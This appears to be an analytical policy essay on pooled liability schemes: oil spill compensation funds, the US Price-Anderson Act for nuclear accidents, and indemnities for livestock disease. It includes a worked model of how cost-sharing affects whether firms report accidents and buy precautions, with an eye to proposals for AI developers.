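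Every ten years the International Group must review who has borne the cost. If either industry has paid more than 60%, it must adjust the terms to bring the split back towards 50/50. The 2016 review found that shipowners had borne 86%, but nobody acted on it because the *Hebei Spirit* case was still open. Another review was due in 2026, and as of November 2025 the International Group was preparing for it. At that time 7,814 ships were entered in STOPIA. If the new figures resemble the old ones, the agreements require a change in shipowners' favour. That may be fair to shipowners, but the test is based only on what each industry has paid, not on whether the change would make spills more likely.

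### Does the levy make anyone choose a safer ship?

Michael Faure and Hui Wang, who study the economics of liability law, argue in *Financial Caps for Oil Pollution Damage* (2008) that the oil regime's cap on what a polluter pays weakens the incentive to prevent pollution and leaves some victims short. The flat levy is open to much the same objection, since oil companies choose their tankers and are well placed to avoid bad ones.

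The usual reply is that oil companies check tankers anyway. Since 1993, OCIMF has run a programme through which its members share tanker inspection reports, so a company can read what inspectors found before it hires a ship. The company has its own reasons to check, because it could lose the cargo, the tanker could wreck its terminal, and newspapers will print its name alongside pictures of the damage from a spill.

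That is a good reply to the claim that cargo receivers have no reason to care, but a poor defence of the levy, because none of those reasons comes from the fund. In the *Erika* case, the Paris court convicted Total of carelessness in inspecting the ship before using it. The incentive to inspect properly came from a criminal court, which had to get around the treaty's protection for charterers to make Total pay. Unfortunately, a cautious lawyer might also conclude that a company faces less legal risk if it never inspects.

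A levy that varied with the quality of the ships each company hired would deal with the objection directly. The inspection reports seem to contain the necessary information, at least for the better-run part of the fleet. But somebody would have to turn thousands of reports into levy rates that contributors in over a hundred countries accepted, and the Fund already struggles to get some governments to report how much oil arrived.

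### Fewer spills, for many reasons

Tanker spills have become much rarer. ITOPF, a spill-response organization funded by shipowners, counted about 79 spills a year of more than 7 tonnes in the 1970s and about 6 a year in the 2010s. Tankers spilled about 3.2 million tonnes of oil over the 1970s and about 164,000 tonnes over the 2010s, even though they were carrying far more oil by then.

This at least rules out the crudest version of the moral hazard objection, that sharing the cost of spills makes accidents far more common. It cannot show whether the funds helped or did some harm that other changes outweighed, because tanker regulation also changed after the first fund began work in 1978. European governments started coordinating their port inspections in 1982. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, a US law of 1990 required double hulls and raised owners' liability, and international rules on double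 hulls followed. Governments sped up the retirement of single-hulled tankers after the *Erika* spill and again after the *Prestige* spill.

The United States is a partial comparison, because it has never joined the international funds. Spills fell there too, which suggests that membership was not essential to the decline. But the country has its own oil spill fund and stricter liability, so its record does not show what happens without a pool.

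### Tankers outside the system

The threat of losing charters or insurance works only on owners who need reputable customers and insurers. A growing number of tankers carry sanctioned oil for customers who ask few questions. The IOPC Funds' *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026) puts this "shadow fleet" at 600 to 1,100 vessels. Many are old and poorly maintained, with obscure owners and little or no insurance. An International Maritime Organization database listed about 520 vessels of all kinds as flying false flags.

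In January 2026 two of these tankers, carrying 48,000 and 116,000 cubic metres of crude, got into difficulty in the Mediterranean, but tugs reached them in time. One had no clear owner and was flying a false flag.

Sanctions do not excuse the funds from paying. If the tanker in the SDR 300 million example had no insurance and its owner had disappeared, the 1992 Fund would pay the full SDR 203 million and the Supplementary Fund the other 97 million. STOPIA and TOPIA would not apply, because they normally cover only ships insured within the International Group. Cargo receivers would pay the whole amount instead of 73%, an extra SDR 81.4 million, and the missing owner would pay less than an insured owner would have.

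The funds' governing bodies have mostly responded by encouraging states to act. In November 2024 they passed resolutions on unsafe and uninsured ships and agreed guidance for investigating spills from them. A year later, Türkiye asked member states to share lists of reliable insurers. Some were willing, but others worried that a published list would go out of date or make bad insurers look respectable. The director thought it premature to put one on the funds' website. The IOPC Funds record that the governing bodies ended the meeting by telling him to keep monitoring sanctions and encouraging states to take the insurance problem to the International Maritime Organization. The secretariat's paper for the May 2026 session also proposed no new measure. It invited members to note the risks and instruct the director as they saw fit.

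The funds can probably do little else on their own. They cannot stop a ship, and refusing to pay for spills from uninsured tankers would hurt the fishermen without affecting the owner. Governments have more direct powers. On 4 December 2026, France, the United Kingdom and more than 20 partners agreed to step up boardings and inspections of Russia's shadow fleet, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026).

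### Do the funds make ships report sooner?

The funds publish claims, payments and levies, but none of the figures above measures how openly polluters report spills. Testing whether pooling affects reporting would require the time between a spill and the first call to the authorities, and some count of unreported spills. Large spills are also poor test cases. The condition of the *Prestige*, for example, could hardly have stayed secret for long, with or without a fund. If pooling affects reporting, the effect should be easier to find in small leaks, near misses and defects that have not yet caused an accident, but the funds hardly deal with those.

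The 2006 agreements might allow a rough test of whether fear of paying delays the reporting of spills. STOPIA raised the amount that shipowners and their insurers pay for a spill from a small tanker, by as much as SDR 15.5 million, and changed nothing for tankers above 29,548 tons. If fear of paying does delay reporting, small tankers should have become slower to report after February 2006, relative to large ones. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, because insurers pay most of the extra money.

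Under the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, an owner who knows of a spill and fails to report it as the law requires loses the cap on liability. The international treaty has no equivalent rule, so it gives owners no financial reward for reporting a spill promptly.

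## Sharing the bill after the accident: the Price-Anderson Act

The companies that finance the oil funds mostly do not run the ships that spill oil. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which several proposals for AI developers copy, the companies that pay for a large nuclear accident could also cause the next one. If sharing the bill makes companies watch each other or be more open about their mistakes, the effect should be easier to see in the nuclear industry than in shipping.

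### From a government promise to an industry one

In the 1950s Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but insurers would provide only $60 million of cover, and claims after a serious accident could have far exceeded that. The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 required plant owners to buy the $60 million of cover, committed the government to pay the next $500 million, and capped liability at the total of $560 million (about $5 billion in 2019 dollars). Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues report in *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021) that power companies and their suppliers said they would probably stay out of the industry without a cap. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and repeated the claim at later renewals.

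In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise to pay with one from the industry. If an accident cost more than the insurance covered, each large reactor would owe a retrospective premium of up to $5 million. The overall cap stayed at $560 million, so at first the change protected taxpayers but did not increase the money available to victims. In November 1982 the regulator licensed the 80th large reactor. Eighty premiums of $5 million came to $400 million, and insurance by then covered another $160 million. Together they reached the cap, so the government no longer owed anything for large reactors. After that, each new reactor raised the cap by $5 million.

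The industry's promise became substantial only in 1988, when Congress raised the maximum premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor. That maximum has roughly kept pace with inflation since.

### What each reactor owes today

Each site's owner now buys $500 million of liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that is the only seller. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, the average premium per site was about $1.5 million in 2025.

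If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of the 95 reactors in the pool split the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The pool still includes San Onofre 1 in California, which closed in 1992. If that money runs out, the owners pay a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. This brings the total available to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Beyond that, Congress has committed to consider further relief, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

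Owners pay the retrospective premiums in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor per year. The limit exists because some owners might otherwise default. Arceneaux and colleagues examined the accounts of selected companies and estimated that these companies could afford at most $20 million to $50 million a year per reactor. Above that, small companies and companies with several reactors might be unable to pay.

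Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage to the public.

- **Insurance** pays the first $500 million.
- **The 95 reactors** share the other $4.5 billion, which comes to $47.4 million each.
- **In the first year** each reactor pays $24.7 million, raising about $2.35 billion. In the second year each pays the remaining $22.7 million, raising about $2.15 billion.

Even if everyone pays on time, the insurance and the first year's instalments cover only 57% of the damage. The table shows what happens as the damage grows.

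| Damage to the public | Owed per reactor | Yearly instalments | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $47.4 million | 2 | nothing |
| $10 billion | $100 million | 5 | nothing |
| $16.3 billion | $165.9 million | 7 | nothing |
| $56.8 billion | $165.9 million | 7 | $40.5 billion |

The figure in the last row is plausible, given plant owners' own estimates. They have to estimate the cost of severe accidents when they apply to renew their licences, and their figures for off-site costs in the most extreme case ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The cap rises if several reactors fail together. The Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion for three reactors failing at one site, but it also cites reports that the Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public.

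In March 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065 without changing the layers of coverage for large reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still listed the same amounts in July 2025. The next inflation adjustment is due in 2028. The rules for small reactors may change sooner, because in 2026 the Commission proposed a new licensing system for microreactors and related amendments to its regulations under the Act.

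Something like the 1957 arrangement still exists for small reactors. The owner of a power reactor below 100 megawatts buys no more than $74 million of insurance, and the government pays for further damage up to the old limit of $560 million. These owners contribute nothing to the industry layer. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors does contribute, but it counts as one reactor, so it would owe at most $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. If small designs replace large ones, the pool could shrink even while the country generates more nuclear power.

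### The plant that fails pays the same as the rest

The Act splits the bill among companies by the number of reactors each owns, regardless of where the accident happened. In the $5 billion example, the owner of the failed reactor pays $47.4 million, and so does the owner of a faultless reactor two thousand miles away. The owner of a reactor that has been closed for over thirty years can owe just as much. There is also no retention, because insurance pays the first $500 million, so the contribution is purely flat.

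A company with many reactors would owe much more. Constellation, which runs the largest US fleet, estimates in the *Commitments and Contingencies* note to its accounts that its share of the industry layer could reach about $3.5 billion, or 22% of the total. It would owe roughly $1 billion for the $5 billion accident even if none of its plants were involved. If a company's only reactor caused the accident, that company would still bear less than 1% of the damage.

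Unlike other reactor owners, the owner of the failed plant faces losses that the Act does not cover, including the loss of the plant itself. The reactor that melted at Three Mile Island in 1979 had been in commercial service for three months. Cleaning it up took about 12 years and cost around $973 million. The owner had only $300 million of property insurance, and other utilities, taxpayers and electricity customers helped to pay the rest. The NRC also kept the undamaged reactor next door shut until October 1985, so the owner lost the income from both.

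The NRC has since required owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilizing and decontaminating a damaged site. Even with that insurance, an accident would leave the owner with a large loss. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour brings in about $315 million a year. The $47.4 million premium in the example is less than eight weeks of that revenue.

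### When fault still matters

The Act works partly like no-fault car insurance, the comparison made in the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*. Payment is fully no-fault if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning an accident that released substantial radiation beyond the site and has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage there. The owner and its insurers then lose most of their usual defences. They cannot argue that nobody was careless or that the victim was partly to blame, and they cannot call a claim too late if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Victims still have to prove their injury or damage, what it cost them, and that radioactive material from the accident caused it.

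Congress added this rule in 1966, when many states had no strict liability for nuclear accidents. Almost all now do, so the declaration matters less. Without one, though, a defendant can still raise some defences and dispute the required standard of care.

The NRC's regulations require an accident to meet two strict criteria before the declaration can be made. The first is that someone off the site could have received a large dose of radiation, such as 20 rem to the whole body. The second is that the accident did serious harm, for instance by putting five people in hospital with radiation injuries or doing $5 million of damage.

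The Act also makes it easy to know whom to sue. The insurance covers anyone who might be liable, including the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts, so victims can claim against the plant's owner. One federal court can hear all the cases.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Insurers arrived in the state capital, Harrisburg, the next day. On 30 March the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. The insurers opened an office on 31 March and paid out almost $12,000 that day, and by 2 April they had advanced money to 2,400 people.

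According to the American Nuclear Society, evacuation payments eventually came to about $1.2 million for 3,170 claimants, an average of less than $400. Another 636 people received a total of $92,000 for lost wages. Families did not have to show that anyone had been careless, or even that radiation had reached their homes. The insurers asked them to return whatever they did not spend, and some families returned a total of several thousand dollars.

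Larger claims took longer to settle. In September 1981 the insurers agreed to pay $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. The last of the litigation ended in 2003. In total the insurers paid about $71 million: $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses. That is about 69 cents in expenses for each dollar of compensation, somewhat less than the dollar or more that Shavell cites for ordinary lawsuits, but a much smaller saving than one might expect from a no-fault scheme.

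One reason is that the NRC decided in 1980 that the Three Mile Island accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. It estimated that nobody off the site could have received more than about 0.1 rem, which is 1/200 of the whole-body threshold. The Act's no-fault rule therefore did not apply to the worst nuclear accident in the country's history.

The decision may have made less difference than it seems. The emergency payments had already gone out, and the 1981 settlement did not depend on a finding of fault. About 2,000 people sued over illnesses, and a federal judge dismissed their case in 1996 because they had too little evidence that the accident had exposed them to harmful amounts of radiation. Even after a declaration, they would have had to prove that radiation had caused their illnesses.

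The accident is less encouraging about candour, because having the public's claims covered did not produce a prompt and accurate warning. The operator, Metropolitan Edison, had $140 million of liability insurance, so claims from the public were unlikely to ruin it. Yet on the first day the state's lieutenant governor complained publicly that the company had given conflicting information and that the situation was more complex than the company had first led officials to believe. Investigators later disagreed about whether managers had misled the state or had failed to understand what was happening.

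### A promise that nobody has had to keep

No US accident has cost more than the insurance layer covers, so in half a century no reactor owner has paid a retrospective premium. Insurers made the quick payments at Three Mile Island with money they already had, so those payments are poor evidence of how fast victims would be compensated if the money had to be collected through 95 separate bills.

A severe accident could also weaken the companies that have to pay for it. After Fukushima, all of Japan's reactors shut down within about fourteen months, and many never reopened. If the NRC closed only the reactors that resembled the failed one, their owners would still lose income just as the first instalments fell due. The estimates of what companies can afford are based on the assumption that most of the industry is still selling electricity.

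Victims might also have to wait for the court. If it finds that claims may exceed the cap, total payments cannot go above 15% of the cap, or roughly $2.4 billion, without its approval. Before allowing more, the court normally has to approve a plan that sets money aside for illnesses that may appear years later. The oil funds have a similar problem when they pay a provisional percentage, but their claimants can usually count their losses within a few seasons, while a cancer caused by radiation can take decades to appear.

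The closest thing to a trial run was a five-day exercise in South Carolina in 2015, with Duke Energy and several government agencies. Arceneaux and colleagues report that it produced a list of follow-up tasks related to the Act, though the NRC saw no need to change the law. While an exercise can reveal confusion over who does what, it cannot show whether a company's shareholders will accept paying for a competitor's accident for seven years.

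### Do reactor owners police one another?

In principle, the equal split gives each owner a strong interest in the safety of other people's plants. If all 95 reactors are equally likely to fail, a company with one reactor has 99% of its expected bill coming from reactors it does not run. But inspecting the other 94 would cost such a company far more than it could save, and every company would rather somebody else did it. The industry therefore needs an organization to do the inspecting if the shared bill is to lead to policing.

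The industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. INPO sends a team, including staff borrowed from other operators, to each plant about every two years. It grades the plants, and the chief executives learn how each other's plants have done. The resulting peer pressure did much of what a fine would do. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that this works because executives learned from the accident that one badly run plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them.

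INPO could put heavy pressure on a plant's owner, as it did with Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The NRC shut down the plant in March 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been pressing the owner to improve for years. In January 1988 INPO's president wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, and the two top executives soon left.

This is fairly good evidence that reactor owners police one another, but the dates make it hard to attribute that to the shared bill. Congress created the industry layer in 1975, and serious self-policing began only after the 1979 accident. Other owners paid nothing under the Act for that accident, because the claims never reached their layer. But they lost public trust and faced new safety requirements, and the NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year.

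Fear for the industry's reputation explains INPO's action over Peach Bottom better than fear of the shared bill does. The letter about Peach Bottom came before Congress raised the maximum in August 1988, so INPO forced out the leaders of a large utility when each of its members risked paying at most $5 million per reactor. A defender of the shared bill could still reasonably argue that $5 million was too little to change anyone's behaviour before 1979, and that the present $158 million is enough to do so.

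An incident before Three Mile Island also suggests that sharing the bill is not enough to get safety warnings passed on. In September 1977, when the industry layer was already law, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake eighteen months later. INPO later set up a system for circulating reports of such events among its members.

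INPO keeps most of its findings private. A campaign group sued for reports that INPO had given to the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. The secrecy probably helps plant staff speak openly to inspectors, but outsiders cannot easily tell how many problems INPO catches or how hard it presses the worst performers.

The industry's mutual insurer has a more direct financial interest in safety. Reactor owners set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) in 1980 to insure their plants against damage and long shutdowns. It is now the only company that sells the on-site cover the NRC requires. NEIL inspects plants and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Its members can owe extra premiums if losses are heavy.

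Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says that insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. The tools he lists include leaving the customer with some of the loss, charging more for higher risks, inspecting, and refusing to insure. NEIL uses several of these, but the industry layer of Price-Anderson uses none, since every large reactor must join and all of them owe the same share. Any financial incentive for safety in this industry seems to come mainly from insurance on the plants.

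Peer policing also failed at Davis-Besse. In 2001 the NRC wanted the plant to shut down early for an inspection of its reactor lid. The owner, FirstEnergy, resisted and won a delay of several weeks. In early 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The company had been trying to avoid the income an owner loses each day of an early shutdown, and pooling accident liability does not reduce that loss.

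### The subsidy argument

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy, because without it owners would have to insure against the largest accidents or set money aside for them. Even if the cap is a subsidy, supporters could be right that the Act assures victims of money they might not get through an ordinary lawsuit, at little cost to taxpayers.

Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) inferred from the premiums insurers charged for the coverage they sold that the subsidy was worth about $22 million per reactor per year under the 1988 rules. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected an error in the method and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office (2008) estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

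The estimates differ so much because they depend on the chance of an accident that has never happened in the United States. The worst estimate in the table leaves $40.5 billion uncovered. If each reactor has a one in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year, the missing cover is worth about $4 million per reactor per year. At one in a million, it is worth about $40,000. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5% chance of core damage over ten years, or roughly one in 19,000 per reactor per year if that refers to the whole fleet. But most core damage would probably release far less radiation than the worst case, as at Three Mile Island, so the lower estimates look more plausible.

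These figures leave out the moral hazard inside the pool, which arises even when an accident costs less than the cap. When damages fall between $500 million and the cap, careful owners help pay for accidents that careless owners cause. By preventing a $5 billion accident, an owner with a single reactor would save itself $47.4 million in liability and save other owners and the insurers the other 99% of the cost.

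The usual reply is that an owner would lose so much from a wrecked plant that liability hardly matters. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) gives this some support. Many US reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sell power on the open market, so their owners lost more money whenever a reactor stopped. Hausman found no sign that safety got worse after the change, and it may have improved on some measures, although some people had feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

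The prospect of losing the reactor gives an owner a strong reason to prevent accidents that would wreck it, though a weaker one if the plant is old and about to close. It gives the owner much less reason to limit how far the damage spreads. Once the core has melted, the owner has lost the plant whether the public's losses come to $50 million or $50 billion. An early warning to the neighbours or a better evacuation plan would save the owner almost nothing on the plant. For each dollar of harm prevented within the industry layer, the owner of a single reactor would save only about one cent in liability.

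## How sharing the bill changes the choice to report and the choice to take care

When a pool covers part of a loss, the share left to the firm affects both whether it prevents an accident and whether it reports one. A reactor owner that pays almost none of the compensation for harm to the public saves almost nothing by preventing that harm, and almost nothing by keeping quiet about it. An invented example can show both effects together, and when sharing the bill leads a firm to report.

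### When is it cheaper to report?

Suppose a firm has had an accident that no outsider knows about. If it reports the accident, it pays its share of the damage plus the other costs of admitting it, such as penalties and lost business. If it doesn't report it, the damage grows. If investigators then trace the accident to the firm, it pays its share of the larger damage, the same other costs, and a penalty for hiding the accident. If they never trace it, the firm pays nothing.

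A firm that simply minimizes its expected costs reports when

sD + R ≤ q[s(D + L) + R + F]

The left side is the cost of reporting and the right side is the expected cost of hiding. The symbols mean:

- **s**: the share of the damage that the firm bears
- **D**: the damage if the firm reports at once
- **L**: the extra damage from delay
- **R**: the other costs of admission
- **q**: the chance that investigators trace a hidden accident to the firm
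- **F**: the penalty for hiding

The extra damage matters because firms that hide a violation clean it up only when the authorities catch them, as Innes (1999) points out in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*.

Suppose D and L are each $100 million, R is $20 million, F is $30 million and q is 0.3. A firm that bears the whole loss pays $120 million if it reports. If it hides, it expects to pay 0.3 × $(200 + 20 + 30) million = $75 million, so it hides.

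If the firm is in a pool of twenty that split every loss equally, s is 0.05. Reporting then costs 5 + 20 = 25, and hiding costs 0.3 × (10 + 20 + 30) = 18. The pool has cut the cost of reporting by 95, but the firm still hides because the pool has also cut the cost of hiding. Even if the pool paid for all of the damage, reporting would cost 20 and hiding 15, so the firm would still hide because of R, which the pool does not reduce.

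A penalty of 60 for hiding would lead the pooled firm to report, since hiding would then cost 27 and reporting 25. A firm that bears the whole loss would still hide, because hiding would cost it 84 and reporting 120. It would report only if the penalty reached 180. In this example, the pool helps candour only by making a moderate penalty sufficient.

### When pooling encourages hiding

Rearranging the inequality shows what the share does. The amount a firm saves by reporting is

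qF − (1 − q)R − s[D − q(D + L)]

A smaller s raises this amount only if D is greater than q(D + L). Pooling therefore favours reporting only when the damage that follows a prompt report is greater than the damage the firm could expect to answer for if it hid the accident. Here delay doubles the damage, so pooling favours reporting only if investigators trace fewer than half of hidden accidents.

If they trace more than half, pooling has the opposite effect. Let q be 0.6 and F be 10. A firm that bears the whole loss pays 120 if it reports and expects to pay 138 if it hides, so it reports. The pooled firm pays 25 if it reports and expects to pay 24 if it hides, so it hides. Without the pool, the firm reports because it fears a much larger bill if it is caught, and pooling removes most of that fear.

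Pooling also encourages a firm to hide a defect that has not yet hurt anyone. D is then zero, so a smaller share can only make reporting less attractive. With the original figures for everything else, reporting costs a fully liable firm 20 and hiding costs it 45, so it reports. Hiding costs the pooled firm only 16.5, so it hides the defect. A firm that could quietly fix the defect would have no need to report it, so this applies mainly where preventing the harm takes outside help or a public warning, which is probably where a report is most valuable.

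A pool that pays even when nobody knows who caused the accident does somewhat better, provided its members are the firms that cause the accidents. Each member then owes its twentieth of the damage whether or not the responsible firm reports the accident. With the original figures, hiding costs 10 for certain plus 0.3 × (20 + 30), which is 25, the same as reporting.

Hit-and-run driving provides a rough test of how much R matters. Most US states require drivers to carry liability insurance, so a driver who stops after a crash often bears little of the victim's loss, much like a member of a pool. A drunk driver who stops also risks prosecution. When states lowered the legal alcohol limit to 0.08, they exposed more drivers to that risk. French and Gumus, in *Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?*, analysed deaths from 1982 to 2008 and found that hit-and-run deaths rose after the change while other traffic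 deaths did not. The rise was 8.3%, according to Florida Atlantic University's summary of the study. This is what the inequality predicts when R goes up and little else changes, though companies with lawyers may respond differently from frightened drivers.

Companies can also avoid finding out what happened, an option the example leaves out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, describes firms and insurers preferring lawyers to safety engineers after an incident, and burying forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It says there is evidence of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI. No-fault payment might help because victims would no longer need to prove negligence, but a prosecutor could still use the findings.

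### The same share, applied to prevention

Suppose the firm can buy a precaution that costs 4 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. If the firm would report an accident promptly, the precaution saves society 5% of 100, or 5 a year. If the firm would hide it, the precaution saves 5% of 200, or 10. Both savings exceed 4, so the precaution is worth buying in either case.

With q back at 0.3 and F at 30, a fully liable firm hides its accidents, so each one costs it 75 on average. The precaution would save it 5% of 75, or 3.75, which isn't enough for it to buy. If it always reported, the precaution would save it 5% of 120, or 6, and it would buy. A pooled firm that reports would save only 5% of 25, or 1.25, so it doesn't buy the precaution.

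Pooling therefore weakens care, but so does liability that a firm can avoid by hiding. It is fairer to compare pooling with how firms actually behave under full liability than with how they are supposed to behave, which is the comparison critics sometimes make. The table makes the fairer comparison at several penalties and assumes that a firm reports when reporting and hiding would cost it the same. The last column is the expected damage plus the cost of the precaution, if the firm buys it.

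| Firm's share of damage | Penalty for hiding | Does it report? | What the precaution saves the firm | Does it buy? | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | no | 3.75 | no | 20 |
| 100% | 60 | no | 4.20 | yes | 14 |
| 100% | 180 | yes | 6.00 | yes | 9 |
| 5% | 30 | no | 0.90 | no | 20 |
| 5% | 60 | yes | 1.25 | no | 10 |

With a penalty of 60, the pool does better than full liability. Pooled firms skip the precaution but report accidents promptly, which halves the damage. Step 4 of the argument for candour relies on this trade-off, which depends heavily on the numbers. If the precaution cut the chance of an accident to 1% instead of 5%, a fully liable firm would still buy it and a pooled firm still would not, but full liability would cost society 6, compared with 10 under the pool.

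Every pooled firm would be better off if they all bought the precaution. Each would spend 4 and save 6, of which 5 would come from its share of the pool's bills and 1 from its own costs of admission. But a firm that buys alone spends 4 and saves only 1.25, while the other nineteen members save 4.75 between them. Like the reactor owners, the pooled firms would need some way to police one another.

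*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the standard model of self-reporting, which suggests that a pool may relieve people of more of the bill than is needed to get them to report. In the model, people who admit a harmful act pay a fixed sanction, while people who stay silent risk a larger one. They admit the act if the fixed sanction is no more than the larger one multiplied by the chance of getting caught. When they decide whether to commit the act, they consider only the smaller of these two amounts. An authority can therefore lower the fixed sanction until it equals the expected sanction for silence without weakening deterrence, and it saves the expense of investigating those who come forward.

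In the example with a penalty of 60, the authority would cut a fully liable firm's bill from 120 to 84 if the firm reported. The firm would report and would still buy the precaution. If a pool cut the bill to 25 instead, the firm would also report but would no longer buy the precaution.

### What only the farmer knows

Governments face the same two problems with livestock disease. They slaughter infected animals and compensate the owners, but they also want owners to keep disease out and report it quickly. Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2008), in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection*, model this as a problem of private information. Before an outbreak, only the farmer knows how much effort went into biosecurity, the measures that keep disease off the farm. The farmer is also the first to know whether the herd is sick after an outbreak.

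In the model, more biosecurity makes infection less likely and outbreaks smaller. A farmer who reports an infected herd loses the animals and some business but receives compensation. Government surveillance may catch a farmer who stays silent. A farmer who isn't caught culls the sick animals privately and sells them for what they will fetch.

Full compensation for lost animals and lost business would remove the reason to take care. Suppose a healthy farm earns π and biosecurity costs b. A careful farmer whose herd stays healthy earns π − b. A careless farmer who reports an infected herd earns π, which is b more, because the government makes up every loss.

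A lower payment encourages biosecurity because farmers bear some of the loss, but it also makes it more tempting to say nothing and sell the animals. A higher payment has the opposite effects, so Gramig and colleagues argue that a single payment leaves farmers with no clear incentive for either biosecurity or reporting.

Their solution combines a fine with compensation and works backwards from the outbreak. The government first sets the fine for farmers who fail to report. Because it can't observe a farmer's biosecurity effort or the extent of the infection, the fine has to be high enough to persuade even the farmer with the least to gain from reporting. Farmers who report never pay the fine, so the government can then set the compensation purely to encourage biosecurity.

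After a farmer reports disease, the government tests the herd to see how much of it is infected. A lighter infection suggests a more careful farmer, so the government pays more than it otherwise would for a light infection and less for a heavy one. The payment may even fall as the infection gets worse. In the US, by contrast, the government paid the market value of healthy animals, so the total payment rose with the number infected. Gramig and colleagues warn that without a penalty for not reporting, this could give farmers a reason to let their herds get infected.

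Even the best scheme in the model leaves farmers taking less care than the government would require if it could watch them. It also works badly for very contagious diseases such as foot-and-mouth, which can overrun a careful farm as easily as a careless one. The size of such an outbreak is poor evidence of how much care the farmer took, so the recommended compensation for these diseases does not penalize farmers for a heavy infection.

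The same logic applies fairly directly to a pool of firms, since the pool often cannot see how careful its members are or which are hiding something. The penalty F serves as the fine, so the share s can be set to keep firms careful. The practical difficulty is proving that a firm hid an accident. Hennessy (2016), in *Culling and Indemnities in Management of Infectious Animal Disease*, agrees that one instrument cannot serve two goals, but notes that a farmer may only suspect disease, and that neighbouring herds may have caught it at almost the same time. He concludes that governments mostly have to rely on rewards. The same would apply to a firm whose accidents begin as ambiguous alarms.

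He also considers the fear of perverse responses to generous payments "overblown", because farmers always bear some costs themselves. More fundamentally, all these models assume that money drives behaviour. Barnes, Moxley and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research in *The effect of animal health compensation on positive behaviours* and found that economists' models assume a link between payments and good behaviour without testing it.

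### Fraser's dissent

Hennessy and Wolf (2018), in *Asymmetric Information, Externalities and Incentives in Animal Disease Prevention and Control*, also concluded that a single payment could not achieve both prevention and reporting. The economist Rob Fraser disagrees. In *Compensation Payments and Animal Disease* (2016), he builds a numerical example in which one payment achieves both if the government sets it at the right level.

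In his example, a healthy herd is worth 100. Biosecurity costs 10 and raises the chance of avoiding disease from 55% to 75%. A farmer who hides an outbreak can sell the animals quickly for 50, but has a 10% chance of getting caught and paying a fine equal to the compensation.

Suppose a farmer who does not mind risk receives compensation C for reporting an outbreak. Hiding it brings in 50 but carries a 10% chance of losing C, so reporting is at least as good when C ≥ 50 − 0.1C, which means C must be at least about 45.5. Biosecurity costs 10 and prevents an outbreak 20% of the time. Each outbreak costs the reporting farmer 100 − C, so biosecurity is worth buying when C is no more than 50. Any payment between 45.5 and 50 therefore makes the farmer both report outbreaks and pay for biosecurity. Fraser gives a range of 45.2 to 50.5 for the somewhat risk-averse farmer in his main example.

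He is right that one payment can do both jobs, but the range is narrow, and he concedes in a footnote that the scope for setting such a payment is "extremely limited". No payment works if biosecurity costs 12 instead of 10, while the range widens to between 45.2 and 60.3 if it costs 8. Real farms differ in their costs, so one national rate would probably fail for many of them. In areas where disease is common, it may fail for risk-averse farmers even when biosecurity costs 10, and he suggests subsidizing biosecurity there.

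The example also relies on a second instrument, the fine for hiding. Without it, the farmer would report only if C was at least 50 and would pay for biosecurity only if C was at most 50, so only a C of exactly 50 would achieve both. The dissent therefore mostly supports Gramig and colleagues, since it shows that one payment can encourage both reporting and biosecurity if there is already a fine for hiding. Both sides also agree that full compensation is too much. Fraser concludes that paying the full market value, as UK law in effect required, almost certainly destroys the incentive to invest in biosecurity voluntarily.

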